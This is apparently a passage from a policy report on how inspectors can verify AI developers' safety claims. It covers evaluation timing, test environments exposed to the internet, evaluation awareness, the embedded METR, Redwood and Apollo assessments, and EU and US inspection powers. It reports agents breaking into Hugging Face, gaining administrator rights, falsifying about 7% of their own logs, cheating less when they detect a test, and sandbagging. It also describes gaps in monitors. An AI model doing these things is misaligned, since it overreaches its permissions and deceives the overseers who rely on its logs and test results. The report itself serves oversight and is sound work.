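To check whether a test result arrived in time to influence the decision to release a model, the inspector can compare the time stamps on the transcripts and grading output with the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. If the example developer approved the release on 3 June and staff finished scoring the hacking test on 5 June, the 12% result can't have influenced the decision, even if the published report presents it as a reason.

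The inspector should also find out when the company set the 20% threshold, because a company that chooses the threshold after seeing the score can always pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for biological risk, but wanted to know what result would have reached it. An inspector could check the version history of the company's policy and test plan to see whether and when staff wrote down a number.

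### Test environments left open to the internet

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their hacking tests had mistakenly run on machines with internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which a model had reached real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the testing company working with it, knew that this was untrue. OpenAI (2026) reported the same kind of fault in tests that Irregular ran on its models.

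An inspector could find a fault like this without knowing much about AI. An engineer uses the test machine to try to open a connection to a web address the inspector controls, look up a domain name and download a software package. All three attempts should fail, and the traffic logs should show no earlier outside connections. The check takes minutes, but it covers only one environment as it was set up that day, so staff need to repeat it for every environment and after every change. Anthropic concluded that checking the access routes carefully beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

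The fault can affect the score as well as safety. A model with internet access may find useful tools or even answers, or it may waste time on targets outside the test. In either case, the developer did not test the model under the conditions it reported.

Checking the configuration would not prevent every incident of this kind. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. According to OpenAI, AISI thought a possible cause of the problem was that nobody had told the models how they could and could not use it. An inspector would have found the network settings as planned, and would have had to read the models' instructions to notice that these rules were missing. Checking the configuration would also not have revealed the previously unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models used to leave an isolated environment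 in July.

Anthropic's review also shows that a complete set of records can be hard to assemble. In a later assessment, the company disclosed that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting files for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found no other cases as serious. Because a company may mistakenly believe it has handed over everything, inspectors should compare the files they receive with the storage system's own list.

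### What a well-run test can miss

The inspector might confirm every row of the table at the start of this section and still not know whether the model is dangerous. One reason is that the test may measure the wrong thing or be too easy to reveal the model's limits. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to Claude Mythos 5's abilities, but would have needed more hard tasks to establish one. If the example developer's 200 hacking tasks don't resemble what real attackers do, the 12% figure may be correct but a poor measure of the danger.

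The biology tests of Mythos 5.2 were ambitious, but their results were hard to interpret. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. However, no report from these exercises had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz considered the model only a modest improvement on earlier ones, but was not convinced that this method would detect a sudden leap in ability in advance.

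Developers can also fail to think of the right test. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of the behaviour behind the 2026 incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An inspector who verified every test Anthropic ran would have had no warning either.

Another reason is that staff may not have got the best out of the model, which might score much higher with better instructions, more suitable tools or more time. In the biology exercise, teams reported significant operational problems that were not necessarily due to the model's abilities, so the scores may understate what it could do. The inspector can ask how staff tried to raise the score and why they stopped. Better still, outside specialists can spend a week trying to raise it themselves. If they raise the example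 developer's model from 12% to 22%, it has crossed the company's own threshold. Even if they fail, a more skilled team might succeed.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a good test run by skilled staff can mislead if the model detects the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. It may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which they call sandbagging. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked separately at how readily four models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so. The distinction matters to an inspector reading transcripts because a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one.

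Anthropic measures awareness partly by examining a model's internal activity. An investigator examines each transcript with tools that read this activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post, takes these figures from the company's reports:

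| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

According to the post, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a reasonable objection. The inspector can largely ignore the 43% if the model merely becomes more polite when it recognises a test, but not if it stops cheating.

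In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), gave models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53% of runs, respectively. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the results hold more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its rate of cheating almost fivefold.

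The research group Transluce reported in August 2026 that models also behaved differently depending on who they believed they were talking to, as Krywko describes. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length when they believed the user worked at an AI company. An inspector working in a developer's offices should therefore send some of the test questions through an ordinary customer account.

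Transcripts may become less useful for detecting whether a model knew it was being tested. According to Transluce, older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to, but newer ones no longer do. Some newer models do still leave written evidence of test awareness. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. According to Ivanov, Apollo Research cited awareness of testing as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

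There is less evidence about deliberate underperformance. If a check like Anthropic's finds no sign of it in 1,000 random transcripts, the rate of visible cases is probably below 0.3%, but the check can't rule out cases that leave no trace in the text. Mowshowitz doubts that a model capable of hiding its abilities would keep admitting it in writing. Forkast reports that one model tried to game a sandbagging test by Apollo Research, but was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried. This suggests that attempts to underperform can be clumsy, though a better-informed model might distort the results more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists stronger hidden abilities and more widespread awareness of testing among the limitations of its assessment.

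These problems make good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR added that ordinary testing before release can't settle the question, and that doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

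With that access, an inspector could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in everyday work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. If the example developer's model took improper shortcuts in 2% of its tests but 15% of its ordinary programming jobs, an inspector could find the difference by sampling those jobs, but couldn't learn from the sample how the model would behave in new situations.

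## What outside assessors found inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026, a few outsiders began to get the kind of deep access that METR had asked for. METR made the first visit, to Anthropic in March, and assessors have since worked inside OpenAI too. They have mainly studied how the companies' AI agents behave and how staff monitor those agents. In its published visits, METR did not try to count accelerators, trace training data or test the controls on model weights, so the visits are not a direct precedent for checking most of the example developer's claims. But they show how much access a company will give, what a few people can do with it, and how much of the result the public may read.

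| Visit | Assessors | Time | Person-weeks, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, March | 1 from METR | 3 weeks | 3 |
| An incident at OpenAI, July–August | 2 from METR, 1 from Redwood Research | 6 days | 4 |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, published in October | 1 from METR, 1 from Redwood Research | 3 weeks | 6 |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, August–October | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff | 11 weeks | 28 |

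### Tests of agent monitoring

In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to find ways around some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. These systems are supposed to detect harmful actions by an agent and alert staff. Charnock and colleagues call the exercise the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The pilot did not cover the rest of the company's work.

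The test revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic's documents had not shown. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. METR judged that none of the new weaknesses seriously undermined the report's main claims. Anthropic received the full 26-page account of the test, some METR staff received a redacted version, and the public got a short summary. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most cases, because a published list of gaps in the monitoring could help someone exploit them, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement of how serious the gaps were.

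A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks on a similar test at OpenAI. In October, METR reported that they had also found new weaknesses. Two tests are a small sample, but at both companies one or two outsiders needed only three weeks to find weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI communicated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR visited OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They described their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August.

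The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The investigation also didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were.

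OpenAI gave the assessors copies of data rather than direct access to its systems. They received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data. They could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

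The original plan was for two days on site. At first the assessors had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. A set chosen this way is likely to leave out agents that didn't join the attack, so it is a poor guide to how many did. After the assessors asked how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August. The assessors noted in their second private report that the data was still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August. This time it provided 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The assessors already had some of these transcripts.

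The assessors then tested how complete the new set was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90% of the activity itself. An inspector could do the same reconciliation at any developer that keeps messages and transcripts separately. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, but it was enough to show that the assessors had most of the evidence.

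Repeat visits also helped the assessors understand what they were reading. They had thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have based their report on about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually saw.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not have read the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens. At an average of two million tokens each, one person reading 300 words a minute would need about 54 working years to read them all.

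The assessors gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using free credits worth about $400,000. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which METR describes as often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one did not make clear that an action it described was plainly malicious. The assessors checked what they could by hand but had to accept much of the analysis without checking it.

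GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents, so the assessors were partly relying on a model to report on its own conduct. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. A model from another developer could have checked the analysis, though OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts. An inspector with more time could also read a random sample of the transcripts without AI help and count how often the AI's summaries were wrong.

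OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the assessors paraphrased some of the rest. It also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained the main model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

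### Logs that agents can alter

METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Inspectors usually trust a raw log more than a summary because software wrote the log at the time, but that reason is weaker if an agent can interfere with the log of its own work. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

An inspector who relies on logs should therefore ask whether the agents could have changed them, and compare them with a record that the agents couldn't reach. In this incident, Hugging Face had its own record of when it cut the agents off, and the transcripts matched it. Records from network equipment or a cloud company could serve the same purpose in other cases. When there is no second record, the inspector should be about as cautious with the log as with a statement from the agents.

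By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had significantly altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. A developer can reduce this doubt by continuously sending logs to storage where its agents can't edit or delete anything. The FDA recommends a similar separation for drug laboratories.

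### How fast research was speeding up at Anthropic

On its longest visit, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps build better AI, progress could outpace safety work. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for this risk.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing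 the result as about two instead of below two.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close the company thought it might be to two. The FDA similarly distinguishes between a figure that matches its source and one that the surrounding records also support. An assessor can quickly check for this kind of problem by comparing the private and public versions of a document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

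METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) quotes METR describing this access as unprecedented. The access included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

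METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Much of the published case depends on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimates from it:

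| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The bottom of that range showed hardly any acceleration. METR suggested that the lower figure for all developers could mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the main estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier to about 1.9.

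Most of the evidence that would help a reader choose between these figures is secret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

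The redactions cover a central part of the argument. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in exchange for the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version. Even the full version might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

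News stories have little room for this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the finding that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago.

### Longer stays at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since agreed to host assessors for longer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also signalled general support for the idea.

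On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, adds that the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

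Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms favour METR more than those for the November report, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR had begun that assessment in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. It isn't yet clear how much the narrower categories will help, because one like model architecture could still cover much of the evidence about how a company trains its models.

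Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The company's protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

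In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in how its work is graded. If both pilots began when the groups announced them, Transluce will finish in late December and Apollo Research in March 2027.

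### What the assessors checked and what they took on trust

The two tests of agent monitoring relied least on the companies' word, because the testers attacked the systems and could see for themselves whether an attack got through. In the other two visits, the assessors checked some information themselves and had to accept the rest.

| Question | What the assessors checked | What they took from the company |
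|---|---|---|
| Did the OpenAI data cover the incident? | They traced 100 random messages to transcripts | OpenAI's estimate that the main message board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same software |
| Were the transcripts genuine? | They searched for falsified passages and noticed no sign of redaction | OpenAI's assurance that it had redacted nothing |
| Which models took part? | They identified two models from the transcripts | OpenAI's statement that it had never intended to release the main one |
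| Did the agreed dates make sense? | They confirmed from transcripts when the attack on Hugging Face ended | OpenAI's reason for starting on 26 June |
| How fast was Anthropic improving its models? | They calculated the rate and tried other assumptions | Anthropic's internal data |

METR judged that OpenAI's 95% estimate was consistent with what it had seen, but did not investigate the estimate carefully. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the message board then, but the reason for the date was outside the investigation's scope. If agents had gained such access earlier, the investigation would have missed some of what happened.

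The assessors replaced some of the company's information with their own work. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The assessors estimated the times themselves, then checked their method against exact times OpenAI had retrieved for 20 actions. That check still depended on OpenAI's records, but the company would have had to falsify them consistently to mislead the assessors.

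An inspector could test more of the items taken on trust if they had the right to search the developer's systems directly. At OpenAI, the assessors had to ask staff for each new set of data. This works if the company cooperates, as METR says OpenAI did, but an assessor can't ask for a file without knowing that something like it exists.

### The dispute over independence

Some critics say the OpenAI investigation should not count as independent. OpenAI could redact the report, limit the assessors' access and decide whether to invite them again. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies for these assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens.

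Relying on AI companies for money seems to be a smaller problem for METR than relying on them for access. The $400,000 of credits for the OpenAI investigation was less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising over six months in 2026. Access is harder to replace, because METR can't study a company's internal systems unless the company lets it in. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Any assessor who needs the company's permission to do the work arguably depends on it operationally.

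METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies. While drafting and editing the OpenAI report, it was aware that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its substantive claims. The admission supports the critics' argument, but most readers would have learned less from a company's own report. An outsider would need to see the earlier drafts to judge how much the changes in emphasis and tone mattered.

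METR's conduct at Anthropic is some evidence that it doesn't just tell its hosts what they want to hear. It publicly questioned how Anthropic had described its own estimate, and said the company might already have crossed a threshold. Cotra went further, saying Anthropic appeared to have crossed a threshold in its policy for "dramatic acceleration". But capture can take years to develop, as it may among resident bank examiners, so a few months of plain speaking don't rule it out.

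Critics also object that companies set the scope. METR published a list of questions for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones on that list, but the agreement left out three important topics, including how the behaviour arose in training. METR replies that it told readers what the investigation omitted. It also praised OpenAI for sharing more data than planned and for bringing in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way.

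The same disagreement has arisen over OpenAI's newer pilots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI says they fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That may well be true, since Altman promised more than the Accord did. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo Research was able to disclose the limits publicly because it had secured the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

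A simpler objection is that the visits had too few staff. The four visits in the table of METR's work total about 41 person-weeks, while a single bank examination by a dozen people takes 72 to 144. METR says its new funding will pay for more work on monitoring systems, risk assessments and incidents, and it now has six people at Anthropic, more than it sent there before. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside OpenAI could currently repeat the July investigation, because the transcripts are confidential and access to the main model is restricted.

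The companies reply that they can't publish everything. Anthropic argues that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. Assessors can also be targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep secrets on the developer's premises, but it doesn't explain why the developer should also decide which questions assessors may ask.

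A company can also revoke access. Amodei described Anthropic's commitment as unilateral, and a company can usually withdraw a unilateral promise on its own. Because METR now publishes regular reports, ending the arrangement would attract attention, so Anthropic has some reason to continue. That pressure would probably be weakest when a company most wanted to hide something, because it might then prefer bad publicity to an inspection.

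## Legal powers, notice and secrecy

A company can't withdraw an inspector's legal right of entry. An inspector with this right can establish more than they could as an invited guest, provided the right covers the building that holds the evidence and the evidence is still there when they arrive.

### Who may enter an AI developer's premises

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, gave the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, a new power to inspect AI companies on site. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Under Article 75a of the Act, *Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials may enter a company's business premises in the EU, read and copy its records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. They can also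 order the company to keep documents. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, a news report on an earlier draft, compared these powers to those in competition law, which officials use to search the offices of suspected cartels.

The power covers only premises in the EU, whereas Anthropic's site at New Carlisle and OpenAI's at Abilene are in the United States. Suppose the example developer has an office in Dublin and all its accelerators in Texas. EU officials could search the Dublin office and question its staff, but they would have no right to count the accelerators. Even if the data centre were in Ireland, the power might not cover it if the developer rented the building from another firm, because Article 75a refers to the premises of the company under inspection.

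The AI Office's powers under Article 75a also apply only to certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, they cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as a chatbot whose developer also trained the model. They also cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include some systems that police forces and banks provide. The duties that depend on a model's training compute are in another part of the act, where the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission demand access to the model but doesn't mention premises. An official in Dublin would therefore probably have a stronger right to ask how the chatbot complies with the act than to ask how much compute was used to train the model.

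*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request access to a model, including its source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would track the Commission's testers, so that the developer can't learn the test questions. When it appoints outside experts, the Commission has to consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against some of the organisations with the most experience inside AI companies.

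American states have relied on reporting and audits. As Charnock and colleagues describe, California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes New York's framework as similar to California's. In this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. But a duty to report doesn't in itself give officials the right to visit the company.

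In the US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required only reporting on large training runs and large cloud clusters. Another order revoked it in January 2025, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence depends on AI companies keeping their pledges. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' agreement to test their models.

| Basis for checking | Example | Who chooses what to examine | If the developer refuses |
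|---|---|---|---|
| Right to enter premises | EU, Article 75a | The AI Office | Police assistance, fines and repeated penalty payments |
| Right of access to a model | EU, Article 92 | The Commission | Fines |
| Duty to hire an auditor | Illinois, SB 315 | The auditor, within the scope of the law | It breaks state law |
| Duty to report | California, SB 53 | Mostly the developer | It breaks state law |
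| Voluntary agreement | METR at Anthropic | Both sides | It loses some reputation |

If staff in Dublin refused to let inspectors in, the Irish authorities would have to help them, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge can check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but can't review whether the inspection is necessary. Under Article 75c of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can also impose repeated penalty payments until the company submits to the inspection and answers questions correctly.

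A developer that refuses access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that would be $300 million, or a tenth of what the example developer's accelerators cost. A company with a serious secret might choose to pay the fine, but it would find it harder to ignore an order keeping its model off the EU market. The Commission can issue such an order in urgent cases if it finds initial evidence of a breach that could cause serious damage.

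### What a developer can change before a visit

Article 75a sets no minimum notice period, and the AI Office can use its powers before it opens a formal investigation. Voluntary visits usually come with plenty of warning. How much the amount of notice matters depends on the type of evidence, because a dishonest developer can alter some types within minutes but can't alter others at all.

| Time available | What the developer could change |
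|---|---|
| A day | Staff messages, the permission list, copies of weights on laptops, any log that its staff can edit |
| A week | Written procedures, missing approvals, staff members' answers, the copy of the training data prepared for visitors |
| A month | The location of a small cluster, and camera footage, which may expire |
| No amount of time, unless an outsider helps | Chip sales records, electricity bills, a cloud company's billing records, outside testers' invoices, hashes lodged with an outsider before the visit |

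Evaluation records are easy to replace. The example developer's 1,000 runs used 200,000 chip-hours, so its 100,000 accelerators could in principle repeat them all in two hours. Staff could then keep the more favorable set of results and change the dates. Altering training data takes longer, since copying 200 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second takes about 44 hours, but that still leaves most of a week to remove documents from the copy.

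Moving hardware is slower still, but a developer could move a significant amount in a month. If a crew can remove 20 racks a day, it could clear 600 of the example developer's 3,125 racks in 30 days. Those racks hold 19,200 accelerators, more than enough to train an undeclared model above the EU threshold at another site. The chip maker's sales records would still list those accelerators. The developer could not repeat a 90-day training run on the same hardware in a month, so it would have to forge the checkpoints instead.

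Some evidence is lost through routine deletion. If a company keeps camera footage for 30 days and gets a month's notice, everything filmed before the notice will be gone when the inspectors arrive. The notice should therefore come with an order to preserve records. The AI Office can issue one under Article 75a, and a voluntary agreement could contain the same obligation.

Records held by outside companies are the best protection against a developer preparing for the visit. Cloud companies' records cover chip-hours, network layout and power draw, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this information already usable for monitoring. But each company's records cover only its own servers, and they are weaker evidence when the supplier and the developer belong to the same group, as at Google and Meta. Where inspectors have the right to contact suppliers, they should do so before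 the developer knows which figures they doubt.

A developer needs to know who is coming, but not what they will ask for. It can vet the visitors and prepare their accounts and laptops months ahead, and the visitors can choose the racks, employees and evaluation runs after they arrive. Charnock and colleagues suggest random spot checks within an agreed period. These would still miss a good deal. If the developer trained an undeclared model for 29 days, four visits a year on random days would have a 28% chance of at least one falling in that period, and 12 visits would have a 63% chance. The visitors would also have to recognise the run.

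| Claim by the example developer | Scheduled visit, a month's notice | Visit at a day's notice | Continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has 100,000 accelerators | Confirms the chips present, but others may have left | Reliable for that day | Also shows arrivals and removals |
| They trained the model for 90 days | Depends on outside records and early hashes | Little better for a run that ended months ago | Assessors can follow the next run |
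| Staff filtered the training data | Staff may have cleaned the copy on show | Less time to clean it | Assessors can see what staff collect and delete |
| 40 people can reach the weights | The list may be tidy only for the visit | Closer to its everyday state | Shows changes from week to week |
| Staff carried out 1,000 evaluation runs | Staff may have replaced some | Less time to replace them | Assessors can register runs before they start |

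Short notice therefore helps most with permissions and evaluations. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous access, partly because it lets assessors check whether repairs last. They warn that a developer that controls the timing of visits may invite assessors when it expects a good result. Visits triggered by an incident, a jump in a model's abilities or a change in its permissions depend on the developer reporting the event.

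How much surprise helps is uncertain, because the FDA's trial of unannounced drug inspections has not yet shown how many more problems they find. Continuous access seems better than surprise for checking the example developer's claims about past events, because assessors who were present at the time don't have to reconstruct what happened.

### Protecting secrets during a visit

Deep access exposes information that competitors and foreign governments would want. Charnock and colleagues collect protective measures used in banking, nuclear inspection, medical research and patent lawsuits. An assessor checking who can access the example developer's weights might work on a company laptop in a supervised room, away from unrelated projects. The assessor could use an account that allows them to open the permission list and access logs but not the weights, and the company could record everything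 they opened.

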